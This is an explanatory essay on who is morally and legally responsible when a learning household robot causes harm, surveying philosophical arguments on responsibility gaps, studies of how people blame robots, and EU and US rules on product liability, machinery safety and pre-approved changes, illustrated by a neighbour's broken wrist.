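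Lauwaert and Oimann also concede that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. For example, a robot might learn that its motors stay cooler when the front door is open, so it starts opening the door, and a toddler wanders out. If no reasonable engineer would have foreseen this, it's hard to blame anyone for the first accident. After that, the maker knows about the danger and has much less of an excuse.

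### Tracing the harm to an earlier decision

If people lacked control when the harm happened, we can look for an earlier decision that they did control. Philosophers call this tracing. In the hallway accident, it might lead to the maker's decision to release the robot or the owner's decision to keep pressing the button.

How much blame the owner deserves depends largely on what she knew. Suppose the manual warned that speed corrections also affect how the robot moves near people, and she had already seen it brush past her son. She then took a serious risk with other people's safety by continuing to press the button. But if the manual said that the robot would always slow down for people, she had good reason to think the button was harmless. In that case, the responsibility lies with whoever wrote that claim or failed to check it.

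A software update could complicate this. Perhaps the button was safe for a year, until a new version began to apply corrections made in empty hallways to crowded ones. The owner wouldn't have known, and the engineer who designed the button might not have either. We would have to ask who approved the update, and whether they should have tested what it did to old corrections.

Lauwaert and Oimann compare the user of an autonomous weapon with an officer who arms a child soldier. If the child kills civilians, most people would blame the officer, even though he couldn't control what the child did. The comparison is less useful for household robots, because arming a child and sending him to war is wrong whatever happens next, while there is nothing obviously wrong with asking a robot to carry the washing more quickly.

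Matthias partly anticipates tracing. He says in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate question from responsibility for what the elevators do. He is right that they differ, since selling without a warning can be wrong even if nobody gets hurt. But when somebody does get hurt, we usually connect the two. We blame drunk drivers for the people they kill, not just for getting into the car. If the maker hid the danger of the button, it would be natural to blame the maker for the neighbour's broken wrist as well as for the missing warning.

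Tracing may also lead to several people. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship's design made things worse. Philosophers call the difficulty of dividing responsibility in such cases the problem of many hands. Lauwaert and Oimann point out that this isn't a responsibility gap, because several people were responsible, even if nobody can say exactly how responsible each one was.

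A robot accident could involve many hands in the same way, if a designer, a tester and an owner had each been a little careless. But they might all have acted reasonably and made decisions that were dangerous only in combination. If nobody could reasonably have noticed that danger, we won't find anyone to blame by tracing.

### Responsibility without control

In their reply to Matthias, Marino and Tamburrini accept that moral responsibility usually requires control, and they do not try to find a culprit. They object that Matthias extends the control requirement to every kind of responsibility. People have long assigned responsibility for damage when the chain of causes was unclear and nobody was obviously to blame.

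Marino and Tamburrini compare makers and users of learning robots with parents, pet owners and factory owners. Parents may have to answer for damage their children do, and factory owners for damage their workers do. For companies, they cite the Latin maxim *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, which means roughly that whoever gets the benefits should also bear the burdens. They think society should decide which kinds of damage from learning robots are tolerable and how to share out the compensation.

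These comparisons support different conclusions. Marino and Tamburrini say that parents are responsible in certain circumstances when they fail to educate, care for or supervise their children adequately. Such parents have done something wrong that they could have avoided. The owner of the laundry robot would resemble them if she kept speeding it up while children played in the hallway. The maxim about benefits and burdens applies better to the maker, which profits from every sale whether or not it is at fault. The owner is also a little like a dog owner, since she can train the robot and shut it in a room but didn't design it.

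The comparison with parents also fails because children gradually become responsible for themselves, which ends their parents' responsibility. A household robot may learn for twenty years without ever becoming responsible for itself.

Marino and Tamburrini say their approach bridges the gap by moving from moral responsibility to another traditional kind of responsibility. This would help the neighbour if she mainly needs money for her treatment and lost wages, but it leaves open whether anybody is morally responsible for her injury. They don't claim otherwise, since they say that Matthias's gap concerns only moral responsibility, but they have shown that society can compensate victims without closing it.

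In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider compensation insufficient. Deciding who pays does not settle who is responsible or how to prevent the next accident. A rich company may find it cheaper to pay victims than to make its robots safer. Compensation also does nothing about a reckless manager whose robots have not yet hurt anyone. The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023) reports Matthias's related view that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

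### Owing an explanation

There may be a kind of moral responsibility between having to pay compensation and deserving blame. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that people can owe their victims an answer even if they did nothing wrong, which he calls strict moral answerability. On his account, you are answerable for a harm if you caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

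Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to say that it had nothing to do with him. The child's parents can demand that he explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed.

Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to do something and don't do it, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who promised to take his children to the beach today, but couldn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Kiener argues that, after the accident, the driver's obligation to avoid hitting people likewise becomes an obligation to answer to the parents.

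On this view, the owner of the laundry robot should tell her neighbour about the button in person and perhaps apologise. The company should explain why it let the button affect the robot's speed round corners. Kiener thinks that harm from AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, because engineers, testers, interface designers and users may all be answerable. In practice, with so many people to deal with, the neighbour may get more apologies than she wants and still struggle to get a useful explanation.

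The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is morally responsible, because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement. You could agree that the driver should visit the parents but call this decency instead of responsibility. Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument, and offers his account as the best explanation of what we expect from people like the driver. Matthias could accept Kiener's account and still say that nobody deserves blame.

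### Four gaps instead of one

There may be someone to blame for what a robot does but no explanation of it, or the reverse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore divide the responsibility gap into four gaps, one for each kind of responsibility. The table lists the four kinds, with examples of how each could fail for a household robot.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How it could fail |
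|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong because of what you intended, knew or controlled | The owner, the engineers and the managers all have good excuses for the accident |
| Moral accountability | Explaining your reasons and actions to other people | The engineers can't explain to the neighbour why the robot took the corner so fast |
| Public accountability | Explaining the decisions of a public body to citizens | A council lends robots to frail residents, but its supplier keeps the training methods secret |
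| Active responsibility | Recognising your duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals, and acting on it | A manager who wants faster deliveries thinks safety is somebody else's job |

Matthias's argument is about a gap in culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that learning machines didn't create this gap, since large companies and bureaucracies can also do harm for which no individual seems culpable. But learning makes it worse by giving people new and often legitimate excuses. If people can count on such excuses, they have less reason to be careful. Victims may also look for a scapegoat, and the owner who pressed the button would be an easy choice.

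Explaining an accident may not show that anyone is to blame for it. Suppose an engineer studies the logs for six months and discovers exactly how the owner's corrections affected the robot near corners. The company can now give the neighbour a full explanation, but that doesn't show that anyone could have known it in time to prevent the accident. Conversely, a manager who knowingly put an unpredictable robot into people's homes may deserve blame even if no one ever works out why it went wrong.

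Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy is "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the machine and the people and organisations around it must together respond to the relevant human reasons. The laundry robot responded to its owner's impatience, but not to the neighbour's need to get past safely. Under the tracing condition, at least one person must understand what the system can and can't do, know that they may have to answer for it, and be able to fulfil that role. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that learning systems may fail the tracking condition if they can reprogram themselves in ways that don't demonstrably follow the reasons of designers and users, as a robot that learns in use might.

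A company could try to satisfy the tracing condition by naming a person responsible for each release, but naming someone doesn't make them blameworthy. A person who has two days to check an update and no power to delay it is a scapegoat. Blaming them would be fair only if they also had enough time and information to check the update and the authority to delay it.

Consent is another problem, because naming someone to blame afterwards doesn't supply consent that was missing. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "consent gap", in which nobody's identifiable consent covers the specific physical thing that a robot does. The paper is about robots that pass tasks to one another, but a version of the problem can arise with one robot. The owner agreed to let it learn, and the neighbour agreed to come in for coffee, but neither clearly agreed that it could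 hurry past the neighbour with a heavy basket.

### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers think there is no responsibility gap, or that it wouldn't matter much. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can include new technologies. He thinks people can hold an AI system to account by imposing sanctions on it and correcting its behaviour so that it does better in future.

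We can correct a learning robot without blaming it. The owner corrected her robot when she pressed "too slow", but nobody would say she was holding it morally responsible for the laundry. If she later presses "too fast", the robot may become safer, but the neighbour could still reasonably ask whether a person had done something wrong.

Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, not in the technology. This fits the cases of ferries and bureaucracies, which raised puzzles about responsibility long before robots did. But it still makes a practical difference when a robot learns during use, because nobody reviews each change.

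Other philosophers think some responsibility gaps are worth accepting. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame. Society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible, both overall and for each person affected. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people don't yet agree on what counts as reasonable care for learning systems. They also don't want engineers to settle this alone, and note that courts have become less willing to let doctors decide what counts as medical negligence.

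Lauwaert and Oimann ask what we would lose if nobody were responsible. One purpose of blame is to prevent the same thing from happening again, but an engineer might do that by repairing the robot. Another is to show that the victim matters, but people can do that in other ways, such as by holding a funeral for someone who has died. Both points are right but incomplete. An engineer has to want to repair the robot or have a manager who tells her to, and fear of blame is one reason companies spend money on repairs. The neighbour may also find flowers insulting if the company sends them instead of admitting a mistake.

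Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further by arguing that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because every option involves a serious moral loss, and a machine could relieve people of having to make them. For instance, two residents of a care home might fall at the same moment when only one robot is nearby. Letting the robot choose whom to help could spare a nurse guilt. The argument doesn't apply to the accident in the hallway, where nobody faced a tragic choice and the robot could have slowed down.

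### Holding the robot itself responsible

The robot itself might be responsible if no human is. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) proposed five criteria for holding machines legally responsible, and tried to avoid the question of whether they have minds. He also suggested that Bernd Carsten Stahl's concept of "quasi-responsibility" might help address the responsibility gap. Both ideas are meant to give a machine some of the functions of a responsible person without implying that it deserves blame as a person would.

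Waltermann, a researcher at Maastricht University, argues against ruling out legal responsibility for AI systems on the grounds that they aren't "real agents". She also rejects the common objection that holding them responsible would let people avoid responsibility by blaming the machine. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers cases where an AI agent causes harm and searching for a responsible human owner or company may be futile. Such cases are easier to imagine with software that copies itself between computers than with a household robot, whose owner is probably easy to find.

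Moral responsibility is harder to assign to a robot. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that it makes sense to hold someone responsible only if blame or punishment can affect them physically or mentally. In their view, present-day machines can't feel anything, so punishing one would be absurd. They accept that this could change. Suppose a scientist replaced your neurons one by one with microchips that did the same job. If you could still feel pain at the end, it would be hard to insist that no machine ever could. But the ability to feel pain wouldn't be enough for moral responsibility. Dogs feel pain, but we don't hold them morally responsible when they knock over a vase with their tails.

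Lowering a robot's reward after a collision resembles punishment in that it changes the robot's behaviour. But it doesn't make the robot understand that it has wronged somebody, and the neighbour is unlikely to feel vindicated by the lower reward.

It is also unclear which robot to punish. If 10,000 robots share one policy, they would all have taken the corner in the same way, although only one met a neighbour there. If the maker restores last month's policy, the policy that caused the accident is no longer running anywhere. A legal system could still make a robot liable, as it does with companies, but the robot would need money to pay. Somebody would have to provide that money, so the legal system would still have to decide which human should bear the cost.

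### Whom people blame

Psychologists have studied how people assign blame when robots and other machines do harm. *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention to use the Robot?* reports that Furlough and colleagues found people blamed humans first, then robots, then the surroundings. People blamed a robot more when the researchers described it as autonomous, though still less than they blamed humans.

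People may judge a robot by features that had no effect on the outcome. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave a robot more blame or credit when it behaved autonomously, even if its autonomy didn't directly contribute to the result. In an earlier study by Hinds and colleagues, people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task. A friendly face on the laundry robot might therefore shift some blame away from its maker.

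Evidence is mixed on whether people judge machines more harshly than humans. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people considered a self-driving car less responsible for an accident than a human driver. In another study, people judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it, blamed the automation and its designers more, and thought the victims deserved more compensation. In a third study, about a military dilemma, people held a human drone pilot far more responsible for cancelling a strike than for launching one, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice.

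These experiments compared autonomous robots with less autonomous ones, or machines with humans. To find out how learning affects blame, researchers could describe the same hallway accident to three groups. One group would read that an engineer had programmed the robot's speed, another that the maker had trained it before the sale, and the third that the owner had taught it with the button. If the third group blamed the owner more, the researchers could add a misleading manual to the story and see whether people blamed the company instead.

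People might also overlook the robot's teacher. In *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, people watched a human or a robot whose behaviour had clearly been assigned by somebody else. They still tended to think that the behaviour reflected the speaker's own attitudes, especially when the speaker was a robot. People might make the same mistake about a learned habit, and decide that the laundry robot is careless instead of asking who trained it to hurry.

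*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence from Noh that ordinary people distribute responsibility across networks of humans and AI systems. Such evidence can help a company or court predict how victims will react, but it doesn't settle who deserves blame. If the manual described the button as safe, the owner would have a good defence even if most people blamed her because she was the only person they could picture.

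## What the law requires when a product changes after sale

The neighbour with the broken wrist can claim compensation without showing that anyone is morally to blame, because legal liability does not always depend on fault. But product law has traditionally judged a machine as it was when the maker supplied it. If the laundry robot moved slowly and safely then, and only later learned to hurry, the maker could argue that the robot was safe when sold.

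European legislators have rewritten much of this law with learning machines in mind. They have adopted the two most important laws, but as of October 2026 neither applied. The new compensation rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and the new machinery safety rules apply from 20 January 2027.

### Fault, strict liability and defects

Under fault-based liability, the neighbour must show that somebody was careless, for example that an engineer skipped a test any reasonable engineer would have run. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution.

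One argument for strict liability, which applies even when the maker is not at fault, is that the maker can spread the cost. If 10,000 robots cause ten accidents a year that cost €12,000 each, the maker can cover them all by charging €12 per robot per year. Otherwise, a victim without insurance would bear the whole €12,000. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) opens with recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law but don't create duties by themselves. They describe strict liability as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

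Even under strict product liability, the neighbour must prove that she suffered damage, that the robot was defective, and that the defect caused the damage. If her evidence on any of these points doesn't convince the court, she loses. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A kitchen knife is defective if its blade flies off the handle, but not merely because it can cut someone.

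Under the current directive, which dates from 1985, courts judge a product against what people expected when the maker put it into circulation, and the maker isn't liable if the defect probably didn't exist then. This makes sense for a ladder, which might have left the factory with a crack or rotted later in the owner's garden, but it works badly for a robot that the maker can still alter over the internet years after selling it.

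The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), originally applied to products marketed "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive covered those marketed before that date. Products marketed on 9 December itself would have fallen under neither, so the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date to 8 December.

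Which rules apply depends on when the maker or importer first supplies the product for distribution or use. If a maker delivers a robot to a shop in November 2026 and a family buys it in January, the 1985 rules still govern it, even if it injures someone in 2030. But the new directive counts software as a product, so if the robot receives a faulty update in 2028, a victim could argue that the update is a new product under the new rules. The articles don't settle whether that would succeed.

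### Learning as part of the defect

Article 7 of the new directive lists circumstances that a court must consider when deciding whether a product is defective, including the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. A court can therefore consider whether people were entitled to expect the robot to stay safe as it learned, as well as whether it was safe when released.

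The recitals go further and state that a maker who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Matthias argued that makers can't fairly answer for what they can't predict. The directive takes almost the opposite approach to compensation, treating the choice to sell an unpredictable machine as a reason for the maker to pay.

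This affects how the neighbour can describe the defect. If she says the robot was defective because it took the corner too fast, the company might blame the owner. She could instead say it was defective because a few presses of a button could make it hurry near people. That defect existed when the company sold the robot, even if nobody was hurt until much later.

A court normally judges a product's safety as of the date it reached the market. If the maker keeps control of the product after that, the court uses the date that control ended instead. Under the recitals, a maker keeps control for as long as it can supply software updates. For a robot connected to the internet, that control may last until the company stops supporting it.

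Makers can still avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. But Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within the maker's control, or from the maker's failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the company hears in May that its robots are hitting people at corners and sends no correction, it can't defend itself by showing that they worked well in March. If it sends a correction that the owner refuses to install, it has a better argument, because the installation was outside its control.

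A company may be able to use the defence again once it stops supporting its robots. If it closes its update service after five years but the robots go on learning, it could argue that it was never responsible for a habit they pick up in the seventh year. A victim could reply that it was unsafe to sell robots that would keep learning when nobody could correct them. The company could have avoided the problem by switching off learning in the last update.

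Article 7 also protects makers who improve their products. Releasing a better version, including a safety update, doesn't by itself show that the old one was defective.

A maker has another defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product reached the market or while the maker controlled it. A company can't rely on this defence just because its own engineers hadn't thought of the danger. The maker of the robot that learns to open the front door to cool its motors might use this defence for the first accident, but the defence would be much weaker if engineers could have found the habit by testing the robot in a hot room.

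Member States may keep existing laws that exclude this defence, and may introduce new exclusions for particular kinds of product if they can justify them. People injured by the same undiscoverable defect in a robot could therefore receive compensation in one country but not in another.

A victim has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Her right to compensation also expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A "substantial modification" restarts the ten years, and the recitals accept that continuous learning can amount to one. The period might never end if every small change the robot learned counted, but if none did, someone hurt by a bad update in the robot's eleventh year could have no claim under the directive unless the update counted as a product in its own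 right.

### Proving a defect in a neural network

The neighbour can't inspect the robot's network, and she wouldn't understand its weights if she could. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, Article 9 lets her ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary. It can also require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form, and in that case a 200-megabyte file of weights would not be enough.

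Article 10 lists several situations in which a court must presume that the product was defective:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

A robot that has learned to walk too fast is less obviously a malfunction than an exploding bottle, because the company could say that every part worked as designed.

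A court must also presume that a product's defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. If the neighbour proves that the robot moves dangerously fast round corners, she won't have to prove exactly how its speed led to the collision.

A broader rule covers technically complex cases. The court must presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulties in proving it after disclosure of evidence. According to the recitals, someone who sues over an AI system needn't explain how its characteristics make her case hard to prove.

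These presumptions help victims, but the company can rebut every one of them. It might replay the accident from its logs and show that the old, tested policy would have hit the neighbour too because she had stepped backwards into the robot's path. The company is much better equipped to do this than she is, because it has the robots, the recordings and the engineers who understand them. Article 9 covers evidence that the company has at its disposal, but it's less clear whether a court could use the article to make the company run new experiments.

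### Safety rules for self-evolving machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets safety requirements that a machine must meet before sale. Its term for behaviour that changes through machine learning is "self-evolving behaviour".

The regulation covers the cup robot in the nursery, but perhaps not the laundry robot. Article 2 excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under European rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with wireless internet probably falls under the radio rules. It is debatable whether a machine that walks round the flat and carries shopping counts as a household appliance, as a vacuum cleaner does.

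If it is, other safety laws still apply. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied to consumer products since December 2024, lists a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the things to consider when assessing its safety. But it has nothing as detailed as the machinery rules.

The Machinery Regulation requires the maker to assess foreseeable hazards arising from the way it intends the machine's behaviour to evolve. The cup robot's maker must therefore consider what will happen if the robot learns to prefer the route past the play area, not just test it on the route it uses when new.

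Annex III forbids a self-evolving machine from acting beyond its "defined task and movement space". This is a legal limit on what the robot may learn, but its effect depends heavily on how the maker defines that space. If the maker defines the cup robot's space as the whole ground floor, both routes are inside it and the robot is allowed to switch to the one with toddlers. A narrower space that excludes the play area would also prevent the robot from bringing the children a drink.

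The annex also prohibits changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. Taken literally, this would rule out much learning in use, because nobody can prove that a change to a neural network could never be dangerous. However, if the state of the art makes one of the annex's objectives unattainable, the maker must get as close to it as possible. Authorities and courts will have to decide whether a maker has come close enough.

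It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times. The regulation doesn't prescribe a method, so a maker might restore an earlier version, retrain the robot or switch learning off. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine should also communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why. A light that shows which way the cup robot will turn could meet part of this requirement, but it would be much harder to explain accurately why the robot's network selected that corridor.

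#### Who checks the robot

Under the Machinery Regulation, a robot that keeps learning needs an independent assessment only if its self-evolving system ensures a safety function. Suppose the cup robot learns its routes, but a separate scanner with fixed software stops it whenever a person is near. The maker can normally do the assessment itself. If the scanner keeps learning to tell toddlers from chairs, the maker must involve an independent organisation, called a notified body. That body assesses only the learning safety system, not the rest of the robot.

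This division makes sense if the scanner works, because a badly learned route then can't do much harm. It is less reassuring for a robot whose ordinary movements are dangerous in ways no scanner detects, such as one that hands out pills.

One method of independent assessment is to examine a specimen and require the maker to build every other unit to match it. This works less well for robots that learn in use, because units that match when they leave the factory may each respond to toddlers differently a year later. The notified body would have to examine how the scanner learns and what limits apply to it, as well as how well the specimen performs when tested.

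The regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving". A scanner that the maker trained and then froze no longer evolves, so in ordinary language it seems to fall outside the category. But the regulation's wording is self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", and a cautious maker might worry that an authority would include the scanner. Who has to test the product therefore depends on a distinction the regulation doesn't draw clearly, between a trained policy and one that keeps learning.

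#### Records and modifications

The machine must be able to record data about its safety software's decisions, and the maker must ensure that these records are kept for a year. A log of safety software versions uploaded after sale must cover the five years after each upload. The records and the log are "exclusively" for showing an authority that the machine meets the safety requirements.

These periods don't match the time limit for claiming compensation. A victim normally has three years to sue, but if she waits 18 months, the record of what the robot decided may already have been deleted. It is also unclear whether the word "exclusively" would prevent a court from giving her the records for a private claim. A lawyer would be wise to ask the company straight away to preserve them.

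Anyone who substantially modifies a machine can take on the legal duties of its maker, but the regulation exempts private individuals who modify their own machines for personal use. The regulation counts a change as substantial only if the maker neither foresaw nor planned it and it creates a need for certain new protective measures. A routine update from the maker therefore won't usually count, and neither will learning of a kind the maker intended. The maker must still meet the safety requirements for the changes it intended, because its risk assessment has to cover them.

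### What the Omnibus changed in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems in general and defines them as systems that may show "adaptiveness" after deployment. Its recitals explain adaptiveness as an ability to learn and so change during use. Because adaptiveness is optional under this definition, a robot with a fixed policy can still count as an AI system.

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is either a product or a safety component of one, and product law requires a third-party assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, the cup robot's learning scanner could qualify, but its route-finding software probably wouldn't.

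The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the data for its later decisions. Suppose a care robot wrongly learns that a resident prefers to be alone. It visits her less, so she has fewer chances to ask it for anything, and it treats her silence as further evidence that she wants no visits.

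Under the AI Act, a substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. But changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider specified them and their effect on performance at the first assessment. For instance, a maker could state that the robot's scanner will adjust its sensitivity within a certain range and never miss more than a given share of people in a standard test. The robot could then learn within those limits without a new assessment after every adjustment.

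In July 2026, before the AI Act's high-risk rules had taken effect, the EU decided that they would not apply directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the Machinery Regulation from one list in the AI Act to another. The aim was to prevent overlap, since the maker of a machine with a high-risk AI component would otherwise eventually have had to meet the requirements of both laws. Only a few articles of the AI Act now cover such machines, including the one that classifies systems as high-risk.

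The European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, the same date the AI Act's own high-risk rules start to apply to AI in other regulated products. The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the new machinery rules must reflect, such as risk management, human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list also includes the section on accuracy and robustness, which contains the rule on feedback loops.

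The list doesn't include the rule about changes fixed in advance, which is in a different part of the AI Act, on conformity assessment. The omission may matter little, since the Machinery Regulation already excludes changes that the maker foresaw or planned from its definition of a substantial modification. But the AI Act's test is stricter, because the provider must also specify the changes and their effect on performance. The Commission could add a similar requirement, but the Omnibus doesn't oblige it to.

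EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, says that the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes and how well it adapts the rules to machines. As of August 2026, the Machinery Regulation had no harmonised standards on AI. Such standards turn general duties into technical tests, and a maker who follows them can presume that its machine complies. If suitable standards written for the AI Act become available first, makers can rely on those.

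The Omnibus moved machinery off the original list but left radio equipment on it. So if the laundry robot counts as a household appliance under the radio rules, any high-risk AI in it would still come directly under the AI Act. But the robot might contain no high-risk AI, because the radio rules generally let makers assess ordinary product safety themselves.

### Changes approved in advance in the United States

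The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed system for planned changes. Since December 2022, American law has explicitly allowed it to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The maker can then carry out those changes without asking the FDA for each one.

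The plan for a robot that helps stroke patients move an arm might allow retraining to adjust the assisting force between 5 and 20 newtons, provided that each new version passes a fixed set of tests. A version that uses 15 newtons and passes can be released, but one that uses 25 newtons falls outside the plan, however well it performs, and may need a new submission.

The FDA's guidance allows for changes that happen automatically and changes that differ between hospitals or patients. A plan could therefore cover learning during use as well as retraining between releases, although convincing tests are harder to write for a robot that adapts to each patient separately.

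The main difference from the European machinery rules is that the FDA reviews the plan before the maker can rely on it, whereas the maker of most European machines decides for itself which changes are acceptable and records its reasons. Outside review takes time and money, which is easier to justify for a device that moves a patient's arm than for one that carries laundry. Review also works only for changes that someone can describe beforehand. If a robot is meant to discover things in use that nobody expected, the plan may exclude the most useful things it learns.

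### What Parliament proposed in 2017

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission to propose legislation on civil law rules for robots. Several ideas in the resolution went well beyond what the EU later enacted.

One proposal in the resolution was to make liability depend partly on who had trained the robot. The more a robot could learn and the longer its training had lasted, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. The resolution warned against confusing skills that come from training with those that come from the robot's own ability to learn. These are hard to separate in the hallway example. The owner taught the robot to hurry in an empty corridor, but its learning method led it to also hurry around a corner with somebody behind it.

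The new directive doesn't assign trainers a share of the liability. An owner who teaches her own robot at home doesn't become its manufacturer. Even someone who substantially modifies a product takes on a manufacturer's liability only if they then supply it or put it into service commercially, as a firm might by retraining and selling second-hand robots. This is simpler for victims, who can claim from the manufacturer without working out how much of the robot's behaviour came from its owner.

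Parliament also wanted the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, like that for cars, with a fund for uninsured accidents. The EU has not introduced this for robots in general. The directive lets countries use or set up compensation schemes for victims who can't recover money because, for example, the liable company is insolvent. It also requires the Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance in its evaluation of the directive, due by December 2030.

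The European Parliament's suggestion of "electronic personhood" attracted the most attention. Parliament thought the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually have a legal status that made them responsible for repairing the damage they caused. In the same resolution, it insisted that responsibility must, for the time being, lie with a human. No EU law has created electronic persons, and strict liability already lets victims claim compensation from the maker.

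The Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims against a careless owner therefore remain mostly a matter for national law.

### A claim for the broken wrist

Suppose the maker supplied the laundry robot to a shop in February 2027, so the new directive applies, and the owner bought it on 1 March. She pressed "too slow" many times during the spring. The corrections she made in an empty hallway affected the robot's speed only when nobody was near, until the company sent an update on 1 August that made them affect its speed around people too. On 1 September the robot came round the corner and broke the neighbour's wrist. The injury cost the neighbour €12,000 in treatment and lost wages.

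She has several people she could sue, and what she must prove depends on whom she chooses.

| Defendant | What the neighbour must prove | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The company that made the robot | Her injury, a defect, and a link between them | Whether the robot was less safe than people could expect |
| The supplier of a faulty component, such as the navigation software | The same, and that the component made the robot defective | Which part was at fault |
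| The importer, if the maker is outside the EU | The same as against the maker | Whether the robot was defective |
| The owner, under a national law based on fault | Her injury, the owner's carelessness, and a link between them | What the owner knew about the button |

The neighbour's most obvious claim is against the company. She doesn't have to show that its engineers were careless or that she bought anything from it. She could argue that a visitor is entitled to expect a household robot to slow down at a blind corner. The company might reply that the manual warned owners not to speed the robot up. A court would consider that warning, but also how owners could foreseeably use the robot, and it is unsurprising that an owner would want her washing sooner. The neighbour had also never seen the manual.

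The company can't avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe in March, because the update was within its control. It also can't reduce what it owes the neighbour by blaming the owner. Under Article 13, a third party's act doesn't reduce the maker's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. But the court might award the neighbour less if she was partly at fault, for example if she had been running through the flat while looking at her phone.

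#### Separating the lesson from the update

To see why it matters that she can recover everything from the company, suppose engineers replay thousands of trips in simulation and find these collision rates:

- 1 per 100,000 trips with neither the owner's lessons nor the update
- 2 per 100,000 with only the lessons
- 2 per 100,000 with only the update
- 10 per 100,000 with both

The collision rate would have been 2 instead of 10 without the update, and also 2 without the lessons, so each accounts for about 80% of collisions. The shares add up to 160% because most of the collisions needed both, so nobody can calculate what part of the broken wrist came from the owner.

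Under the directive, the company owes the neighbour the full €12,000 if the court finds the robot defective. The company may then try to recover some of that from the owner under national law. If a court decided that the owner should bear a quarter, the owner would owe the company €3,000. The company can't use its terms of sale to limit what it owes the neighbour.

If the robot had broken the owner's wrist instead, the company could argue that her own fault had contributed, and the court could reduce her compensation or refuse it. The same might apply if her young son had pressed the button, since the directive also covers the fault of people for whom the injured person is responsible.

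#### Suing the owner

A claim against the owner depends much more on the country. In Germany, the neighbour would generally have to prove that the owner was careless, which would depend on what the owner had seen the robot do and what was in its manual. In France, people can be liable without fault for damage done by things in their keeping, so the dispute might be over whether the owner or the company actually controlled the robot. The new directive leaves both kinds of claim intact.

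The owner's household insurance might pay, depending on the policy. An insurer could reasonably ask whether the robot learns in use and who is allowed to teach it.

#### What a court would still have to decide

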